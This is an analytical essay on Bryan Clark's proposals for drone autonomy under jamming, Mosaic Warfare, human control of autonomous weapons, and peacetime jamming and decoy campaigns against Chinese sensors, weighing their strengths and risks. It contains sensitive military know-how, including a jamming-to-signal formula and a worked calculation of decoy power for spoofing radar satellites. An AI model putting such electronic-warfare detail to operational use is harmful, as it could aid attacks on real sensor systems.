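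Some of the benefit may not need new technology. Mosaic's lead in the number of simultaneous actions narrowed in the final game, when experienced Traditional players let subordinate crewed units work out their own tactics. The Traditional players lost much of that speed as casualties mounted and they returned to detailed planning. A fairer comparison would give the Traditional team good planning software too, which the authors agree might speed it up.

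### When nobody can reach the drone

A basic drone that loses its link flies to preset points or returns home. A more capable one finishes an attack on a target its pilot has already chosen. The most capable search an area and select a target themselves. In all three cases a person sets the task beforehand and the machine determines how to carry it out, though how much is left to the machine varies. Nobody can correct a mistake until contact returns.

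Clark and colleagues expect Mosaic units to work alone once they have a task and to report when they can. They don't think every unit needs AI for this. Machine learning would help some units recognize targets or avoid threats, and smarter units would reduce the demands on the commander's planning software.

The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far of drones under jamming, with an estimated 200,000 remote-controlled drones launched every month. Neither army publishes reliable figures for how many it loses to jamming rather than to gunfire, bad weather or pilot error. The clearest evidence that jamming works is the effort both sides put into getting around it.

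Jamming is usually worst near the target, because the drone is flying away from its pilot and toward the jammer. With similar antennas and a clear line of sight, the ratio of jamming to control signal at the drone is

$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_j}{P_c}\left(\frac{R_c}{R_j}\right)^2$$

where $P_j$ and $P_c$ are the power of the jammer and of the pilot's transmitter, and $R_j$ and $R_c$ are their distances from the drone. If both transmitters have the same power, the signals are equally strong when the drone is halfway between them. When the pilot is 10 kilometers away and the jammer only 500 meters away, the jamming is 400 times stronger.

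Many Ukrainian drones now have terminal guidance, which lets them steer themselves over the last several hundred meters to the target if jamming breaks the link. A drone flying at 100 kilometers per hour covers 500 meters in 18 seconds, so it is finishing an attack that a person has just chosen. Terminal guidance is useful against a jammer mounted on a vehicle, but it does little for a drone that loses its link several kilometers out, before the pilot has found a target.

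Both armies also keep moving their control links to frequencies that the other side's jammers don't yet cover. People do most of this work between flights, while a cognitive radio is supposed to do it during the flight. The constant changes are good evidence that this ability would be valuable, but they don't show that it is ready. Jamming also carries its own risk, as JED's March summary cited reports that Ukrainian forces had hijacked Russian jamming signals to target command centers.

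Fiber-optic control gets around radio jamming without autonomy. The drone unspools a thin cable as it flies, which carries the pilot's commands and the camera picture. A radio jammer cannot affect the cable, and enemy listeners have no control signal to detect. But the spool adds weight and limits range, and the cable can snag or break. Fiber-optic control works well along a front line where the pilot sits a few kilometers behind the fighting, but it would be far less useful across the western Pacific, where Clark most wants uncrewed systems.

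Cable also doesn't reduce the number of people needed. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike has a pilot for every drone, another operator watching sensor and electronic warfare feeds, and an engineer. CSIS argues that large numbers of drones will need software that assigns tasks, tracks each aircraft and keeps them out of each other's way, and that people overlook this software more often than anything else. This supports Clark's interest in planning software. It also means that the war in Ukraine has not yet tested a force like Mosaic, in which one commander directs a changing mix of uncrewed units. So far, the war has shown the value of cheap drones, quick changes and a few seconds of autonomy.

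### Changing tactics to suit the drones

Clark's later work stays much closer to existing equipment. In 2023, Patt and Clark argued in *Unalone and Unafraid* that the Pentagon should change its tactics to use the uncrewed systems already available, instead of designing new ones to replace crewed ships and aircraft in their current roles. They compare this to a factory or warehouse, where rearranging the work around the available robots is usually faster than building a robot that can do everything a human worker did.

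They stress scale. A small fleet of drones cannot cover many tasks or keep fighting for long, so each drone has to be cheap. That means leaving out strong self-defenses and limiting each one to a few functions. But simple drones depend on other units, which makes integration the hard part. Patt and Clark use the Navy as their main example and make four recommendations:

- **A formal process for near-term problems.** The services and the defense secretary's office would work with field commanders to define a problem, experiment with available equipment, connect it and refine it in use.
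- **An Innovation Office.** It would manage this process and have money it could move from research into purchasing.
- **Managers who link experiments to purchasing.** They would contract for equipment and services while the experiments were still going on.
- **Managers for shared software.** The government would own the interfaces between vehicles, equipment and command software, and vendors would have to show that their products can connect.

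This plan is more practical than Mosaic Warfare because it doesn't have to wait for software that can assemble an entire force. It also fits Ukraine's experience, which the paper cites. The hard part is getting the Pentagon to give the new office real control over money. The Pentagon's earlier spectrum reforms failed largely because nobody had that control.

More drones alone would not achieve what Patt and Clark want. Clark (2023) testified that officials had said little about Replicator, then a new Pentagon drone initiative, except that it would field thousands of uncrewed systems. The Army has since set a goal of producing at least a million drones by 2028. Without the tactics and software to combine them, many of those drones would each need their own pilot and a working radio link.

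### Testing, mistakes and human control

Systems that learn during a mission are difficult to test because their behavior can change after the test. Clark and colleagues accepted in 2019 that the Pentagon needed new testing processes and rules for managing data before it could field cognitive equipment. In an April interview summarized by JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026), Clark called for more virtual testing, and for instruments on deployed units so that engineers can collect results in the field instead of waiting for time on a test range. He said the US could not have a force that adapts quickly without these changes.

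Virtual tests would let engineers try far more situations than a range could, but their value depends on how accurately they simulate the enemy. *Mosaic Warfare*, by Clark and colleagues, describes the underlying shortage of data. Deep neural networks need large amounts of data that closely resemble what they will meet in use, but data on jamming enemy air-defense radars are scarce and may come from imitation radars. The paper suggests methods that can learn from less data, such as Bayesian inference, which updates an initial estimate as evidence comes in. These methods help with the shortage, but they cannot reveal a radar mode that China has never switched on where Americans could record it. Data from deployed units would help more, although much of it would arrive only after the fighting had started.

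Misidentification is a greater danger for a drone than for a jammer, because a jammer that picks the wrong signal can often try another. Haigh recalls a 2017 study in which researchers fooled an image-recognition model by putting sticky notes on stop signs. She blames a narrow set of training examples and considers more varied data the best protection. Her advice is good, but an enemy will look for disguises that the data don't include. She also recommends homomorphic encryption, which keeps data encrypted even during processing. This can prevent an intruder from reading the data, but a convincing decoy could still fool the drone.

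The safeguards Clark and colleagues propose mostly concern plans. They want the software to explain its proposals, for example with a diagram of how the units would move and communicate. Commanders would check its recommendations closely at first and rely on it more as it built up a good record. None of this would stop an isolated drone from mistaking a bus for a military truck. Ukrainian terminal guidance reduces that risk somewhat because it works only over a short distance, so a pilot has usually seen the target moments before it takes over. A drone that searches for its own targets lacks that protection.

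The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* puts the responsibility on the commander, who decides how much authority to give a machine. A commander might allow it only to search an area. In a major war, if there are no civilians in the area, the commander might also allow it to find and destroy targets there. This makes clear who is accountable, but it works less well if the commander's information is out of date, because civilians can enter an area after the drone loses contact.

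Human control can also conflict with the speed Clark wants. In a study he co-wrote, he acknowledges that repeatedly revising a plan would use up some of the time Mosaic is supposed to save. Studying every proposal would also take time, but a commander who approves them in seconds may exercise little real control. The wargame players mostly accepted what the software offered, even though they were under far less pressure than a junior officer who has just lost contact with headquarters.

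## Can jamming and deception deter an attack by making an opponent doubt its sensors?

Clark's *Winning the Fight for Sensing and Sensemaking* considers the contest in peacetime rather than wartime. He wrote it as a chapter for a December 2024 symposium of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, and the Hudson Institute published a report under the same title in 2025. He starts from China's advantage in missiles, since the PLA has thousands of launchers for guided weapons and he doubts that American air defenses in the western Pacific can catch up. Jamming would help once a war began, but as he told the electronic warfare podcast From the Crows' Nest, China has enough missiles that one will eventually get through. If defenses and jammers together stopped 95 percent of incoming missiles, the chance of stopping every missile in a group of 60 would be less than 5 percent.

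Clark therefore wants the US to start jamming and deceiving Chinese sensors long before any war, so that commanders in Beijing never feel sure they could find their targets. Part of this is counter-sensing, which corrupts what the sensors detect. The rest targets sensemaking, the step that turns sensor data into a judgment of what the other side is doing and how to respond. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *Dominating the Digital Space* (2025) contains a similar proposal, with an opponent's AI models among the targets.

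### How China would find a ship

China can target an airfield from a map, but it needs recent reports to target a ship because ships move. Half an hour after a satellite detects a destroyer traveling at 30 knots, the ship could be anywhere in an area of about 2,400 square kilometers. The PLA gets these reports from its reconnaissance-intelligence system, which combines satellites, ground radars, listening posts, aircraft, ships and sonar.

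Clark thinks satellites that listen for radio and radar signals are probably the system's main sensors. From geostationary orbit, one satellite can cover almost a hemisphere and recognize a radar by its frequency and pulse pattern, but it can locate the radar only roughly, because an error of a tenth of a degree at that height is more than 60 kilometers on the ground. Satellites in low orbit locate it more accurately by taking several bearings as they pass. Imaging satellites can then examine the suspected location with radar, which works at night and through cloud, or with ordinary and infrared cameras, which can identify a wider variety of targets, and aircraft can go closer. Sensor fusion merges these reports into a single track for each target.

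Senior commanders use the resulting picture to direct missile units themselves. They can do this because nearly all those units are on Chinese soil, within easy reach of secure communications. Clark suspects that senior commanders also don't fully trust their field commanders. He thinks this centralized control makes the system fragile, since giving senior commanders a false picture could mislead the entire force.

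In Clark's account, AI helps operators fuse sensor data and predicts what US forces will do next by comparing what the operators see with past US operations and doctrine. Clark (2025), in *Mobilizing for the "Invisible War"*, says that China can use peacetime to build a "pattern of life" for American units, much as US forces did with insurgents. A model trained on those habits would be of little use for prediction if the habits changed.

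This is plausible, but Clark is predicting how Chinese software will work, not describing a known system. PLA thinkers do expect AI to be the defining component of a coming stage of "intelligentized" warfare, according to the Atlantic Council's *Information Fires* (2026). But a competent model might also flag an unfamiliar formation and prompt someone to send an aircraft to look.

### Hiding real ships among false ones

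In the campaign Clark outlines, US ships and aircraft transmit as little as possible while uncrewed vessels imitate them. A decoy doesn't need the power of a destroyer's main radar, because a destroyer trying to hide would run its radar at low power. A decoy can imitate ground troops by carrying the same radios they use.

Radar satellites are also easier to fool than one might expect. A decoy can receive the satellite's pulse and send back an altered copy that resembles the echo of a large ship. To match the strength of a real echo, it must radiate

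$$P_{\text{decoy}} = \frac{P_s G_s}{4\pi R^2}\,\sigma$$

toward the satellite, where $P_s$ and $G_s$ are the power and antenna gain of the satellite's radar, $R$ is the distance and $\sigma$ is the radar cross section of the imitated ship. For a 5-kilowatt radar with a gain of 30,000, at a distance of 800 kilometers, and a ship with a cross section of 10,000 square meters, the answer is about 0.19 watts. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Clark thinks an uncrewed boat could do the job. Hiding a real ship behind radio noise takes more power, because the satellite's processing strengthens genuine echoes much more than it strengthens noise.

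Cameras are the plan's weak point. They transmit nothing, so US forces would have to learn from other sources where they are before dazzling them with lasers. Inflatable decoys with heaters inside can pass for missile launchers from more than several hundred yards away. Clark concedes, though, that militaries will struggle to make visual decoys of anything as large as a ship, so on a clear day one good photograph could show that a suspected carrier is a small boat.

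He also accepts that deception would work only for a limited time. Chinese operators could compare several sensors looking at the same place and, with help from AI, eventually work out what was really there. He proposes disrupting this comparison. Small drones could jam the radio links of Chinese early-warning aircraft, and malicious code could change the format of their messages so that a report arrives late or seems to concern a different location. Many PLA networks are not connected to the internet, so the US would have to send the code by radio into an antenna. This is the most speculative part of the scheme because it requires detailed knowledge of the equipment behind the antenna.

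Such attacks also make it harder to distinguish jamming from hacking. Field commanders usually control jamming, which ends when the operator switches the jammer off. Offensive cyber operations generally need approval from senior commanders, the defense secretary or the president, because the code can persist and spread. Clark suggests having leaders approve types of attack in advance and letting local commanders choose when to use them.

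An opponent that correctly detects a force may still not learn its plan. If a carrier always sails with the same escorts in the same pattern, Chinese analysts can pick it out among the decoys. Clark would remove that clue by mixing crewed and uncrewed units in new combinations, as in the disaggregated force he had proposed earlier. Allies could still reveal the carrier by accident. In one of his examples, Japanese ships maneuver around a jammed patch of sea in a way that shows a carrier is inside. The US shares fewer electronic warfare secrets with Japan than with Australia, so he would give Japan a sanitized version of the plan.

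### A message that only Beijing receives

Clark describes much of this as dissuasion, which means steering Chinese leaders toward less destructive options while war is still a distant prospect. Once a country is moving quickly toward war, he thinks only the prospect of certain failure or intolerable punishment is likely to stop it. He doesn't claim that his campaign would make an invasion of Taiwan impossible, because China might have enough missiles to succeed even with poor information.

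He wants most of the campaign to be covert. When Philippine ships openly defy China's coast guard, Beijing has to respond forcefully or lose face. If the US jams a Chinese satellite, hardly anyone else will notice, and Chinese officials may prefer not to complain because that could confirm a weakness. The US can then watch how the PLA reacts. If the PLA changes the satellite's orbit or sends out more patrol aircraft, the satellite was probably important or already under suspicion.

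Clark also thinks jamming and decoys would give the US and its allies a middle option near China, where they often have to choose between a small response that leaves their forces exposed and a large one that makes them look like the aggressor. The US would first have to change its policy of treating the jamming of sensors in peacetime as an offensive act, a view he says China and Russia do not share.

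### Good enough, in large numbers

China will probably fix a weakness once the US has revealed it, so each trick will work for only a limited time. Clark estimates that a long competition could require thousands of different jamming techniques, decoy signals and cyber tools. If the US wanted ten working at any time and each lasted a month, it would need about 120 a year. Clark doesn't say how long each would last or what it would cost, and the size of the program depends on both.

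The Pentagon has equipment that protects ships and aircraft, plus a small number of highly secret "silver bullets" that it saves for war. But Clark wants many "brass" and "bronze" bullets, which only have to make the PLA doubt a sensor and spend time on a countermeasure.

Private companies have trouble supplying jamming and deception tools. An interceptor missile works against many kinds of drone, so its maker needs only general knowledge of the target. But a company building a tool to attack a particular radar's software has to know how that radar works, which usually requires access to classified information. The Pentagon also tends to pay for this work by the hour, so investors have little prospect of a return. Its virtual test environments mostly belong to individual programs or military services, and newcomers can rarely use them.

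Clark proposes opening those environments to a consortium of vetted companies. Engineers could try an effect against a digital model of a Chinese system without Chinese satellites watching. His production model has six steps:

1. Officials describe a current operational problem or opportunity without prescribing the solution.
2. Companies in the consortium test and refine possible effects in the virtual environment.
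3. The Pentagon decides which to fund, according to the urgency of the problem and the promise of the solution.
4. Engineers build prototypes and test them with real hardware connected to the simulation.
5. The Pentagon buys the successful ones at commercial prices and integrates them into drones, radars and other equipment.
6. Operators report how they perform, and testers check the new combination before wider use.

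This is the most practical part of the work, and it answers the question the Pentagon's research and engineering office commissioned Clark's study to address, which was how to draw more companies into electronic and cyber warfare. National Defense University's *Electromagnetic Warfare* (2025) supports the diagnosis, finding that American policy, industry and acquisition had not kept pace with rivals. A better supply of jammers and decoys would be useful in a war even if the deterrence theory were wrong. The virtual tests would still depend on an accurate model of the Chinese sensor.

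### Adapting faster than the opponent

In *The Quick and the Dead* (March 2026), Clark, Crone and Patt apply the same reasoning to the whole military, arguing that a force that adapts faster over repeated engagements can defeat one with better weapons. Drones, digital radios, satellite communications and AI are now widely available, so a new weapon seldom gives its owner a lasting lead. They compare this to nineteenth-century railroads. Every major European power had them, but Prussia organized its army to use them and could concentrate troops faster than its enemies could react.

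If an opponent needs four weeks to counter anything new, a force that introduces an improvement every eight weeks has an advantage half the time, and one that does so every four weeks always has one. A force that waits two years for a much better system has an advantage only about 4 percent of the time. This assumes that everything is equally easy to counter, which is roughly true of radio frequencies but not of a large stock of missiles or a base close to Taiwan.

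The Hudson Institute calls its method "adaptation in contact." Units collect data when they meet an opponent, engineers use the data to change tactics, software or equipment, and the force receives the tested change before the opponent can respond. This differs from making quicker decisions during a battle because the changes come between engagements. It also differs from the Pentagon's usual practice of improving a product until it is finished, because the force has to keep adapting as the opponent does.

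In a 2026 interview with From the Crows' Nest, Clark said that confrontations short of war already show China how its neighbors and the US react, and that the US should learn from them in the same way. The US could also display tactics it never intends to use, so that China prepares for the wrong ones.

Clark and his co-authors identify three institutional barriers. The people who fight are separated from the people who buy equipment, and intelligence agencies are separated from military operations. A recorded radar signal may be out of date by the time officials clear it for engineers to use, so Clark would use software to remove the details that reveal how the US obtained it. The third barrier is a budget process that relies on the same long forecasts as gap planning. Clark says officials have to plan about three years before the money arrives, although Congress has begun letting some acquisition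 managers move funds within their portfolios.

Hudson researchers want the Pentagon to get past these barriers by building "digital rails": data links from intelligence sources to engineers, simulations for testing changes, and secure channels that can deliver an update to the field within hours. Different missions would have their own update loops, so a jammer that needs weekly changes would not have to wait for a slower program. Equipment that keeps changing is harder to maintain and to train people on, so Clark would give each region some specialised units, supported largely by contractors, alongside a general force with common training.

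The war in Ukraine is good evidence that adaptation matters, but weaker evidence that it wins wars. Clark himself says the war is in stalemate partly because Russia has also learned to adapt. *Beyond the Battlefield*, a summary of a computer simulation of the war, reports that the side that adapts fastest to protect and repair vital infrastructure gains the long-term advantage. That gives the theory some support, although repairing infrastructure is a different problem from deceiving satellites. SCSP's *Adaptation War* (2025) describes a bloc of American adversaries in which a lesson learned by one can reach them all. A deception that the US uses against Russia might therefore no longer work by the time the US tries it on China.

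China may learn faster than Clark assumes. He told the podcast that China relies on long-range missiles and has no real "plan B" if the US finds a way to counter them. But *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, says that American acquisition cannot match the pace China achieves by combining military and civilian technology. Even if China's generals remain inflexible, its engineers could weaken Clark's campaign by fixing the country's sensors quickly.

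### Would doubt prevent an attack?

The best case for Clark's theory is a surprise invasion of Taiwan. China would have to find and disable moving ships and aircraft quickly, and an error could leave its troops exposed at sea, so leaders who doubted their sensors would have a good reason to wait. The Cold War offers some precedent: according to War on the Rocks, the US revealed the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft in a way that helped make the Soviet Union question its own capabilities. But Clark's effects would be secret and many would be easy to fix, whereas those aircraft were publicly known and the Soviet Union could not fix its air defenses with a software update.

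Secrecy is another difficulty. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal*, find that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the adversary can counter it. Clark's cheap effects fit the first condition well because he plans to keep making more, but they fit the second badly because he expects China to fix each weakness. Each decoy the PLA identifies would also give its AI another example to learn from. Varying the decoys would help, but over several years the campaign could still make the AI better at recognizing them.

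Doubt can also lead to worse decisions. The Cove, an Australian Army website, warns that unreliable information is often more dangerous than none. A commander who knows a satellite is blind can allow for it, but one who trusts a false picture may shoot at the wrong ship. A sudden loss of coverage could also look like the start of an American attack, particularly since Clark wants the peacetime tools to suggest what the US could do in a war.

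Clark recognises part of this danger. He writes that a confused attacker might fire more weapons or send aircraft close to US forces, but counts this as a benefit because it denies China the option of a small, controlled strike. If sinking a destroyer takes eight missiles and China cannot tell the ship from four decoys, it has to fire 40. That might persuade its leaders not to attack, but if they attacked anyway, the war would begin on a larger scale.

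The prospect of better American deception could also prompt an earlier attack. Suppose Chinese leaders put their chance of a successful invasion at 70 percent now and expect American deception to cut it to 40 percent within five years. They would have less reason to invade if they could live with the status quo, but a reason to go early if they were determined to take Taiwan eventually. Clark doesn't work through this case. Briefly jamming one satellite in a quiet year seems unlikely to start a war, but the risk would rise sharply in a crisis, when Washington would be most tempted to jam more.

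Successful jamming and deception might also lead China to choose a different kind of attack. Clark expects that doubt about sensors would make an invasion less attractive and a blockade more so, and he considers a blockade slower and easier to stop. But he is inconsistent about blockades. He says at one point that Chinese forces would need an accurate, timely picture to enforce one, and later that a blockade doesn't depend on timely, centrally organized targeting. He also notes that the PLA could concentrate more missiles on each target in a blockade. The campaign he proposes might therefore push China toward the situation in which its missile advantage is greatest.

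Finally, it would be hard to know whether jamming and deception were deterring China. Clark and his co-authors say that better infrastructure for adaptation could turn deterrence into a "measurable control problem," in which the US makes a move, observes the response and adjusts. In the 2025 interview, Clark suggested that a lack of reaction would mean China did not much care about the weakness. It could also mean that the PLA failed to notice, or noticed and hid its concern. Visible reactions are ambiguous too. Suppose the PLA sends out aircraft after 60 percent of the decoy operations that worry it and, routinely, after 30 percent of those that don't. If the probability that China is worried starts at one half, seeing one such flight raises it only to two thirds.

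Repeating the test would narrow that uncertainty, but it would measure the behavior of sensor operators, and China's top leaders are the ones who decide whether to invade. The Atlantic Council says the US military usually counts its own activity, such as the number of ships it sends through the Taiwan Strait, instead of measuring the effect on China. It also cites research suggesting that US operations around Taiwan reinforce Beijing's story of American encirclement. The Atlantic Council says suitable AI tools for analyzing perceptions and sentiment already exist. Such tools may be good at tracking public opinion, but they would have much less data on a few leaders who keep their views of Taiwan secret. Clark expects that Japan and Australia would see China backing away from an invasion but wouldn't be sure why. American officials would know about the jamming, but they would have much the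 same trouble proving that it was the reason.
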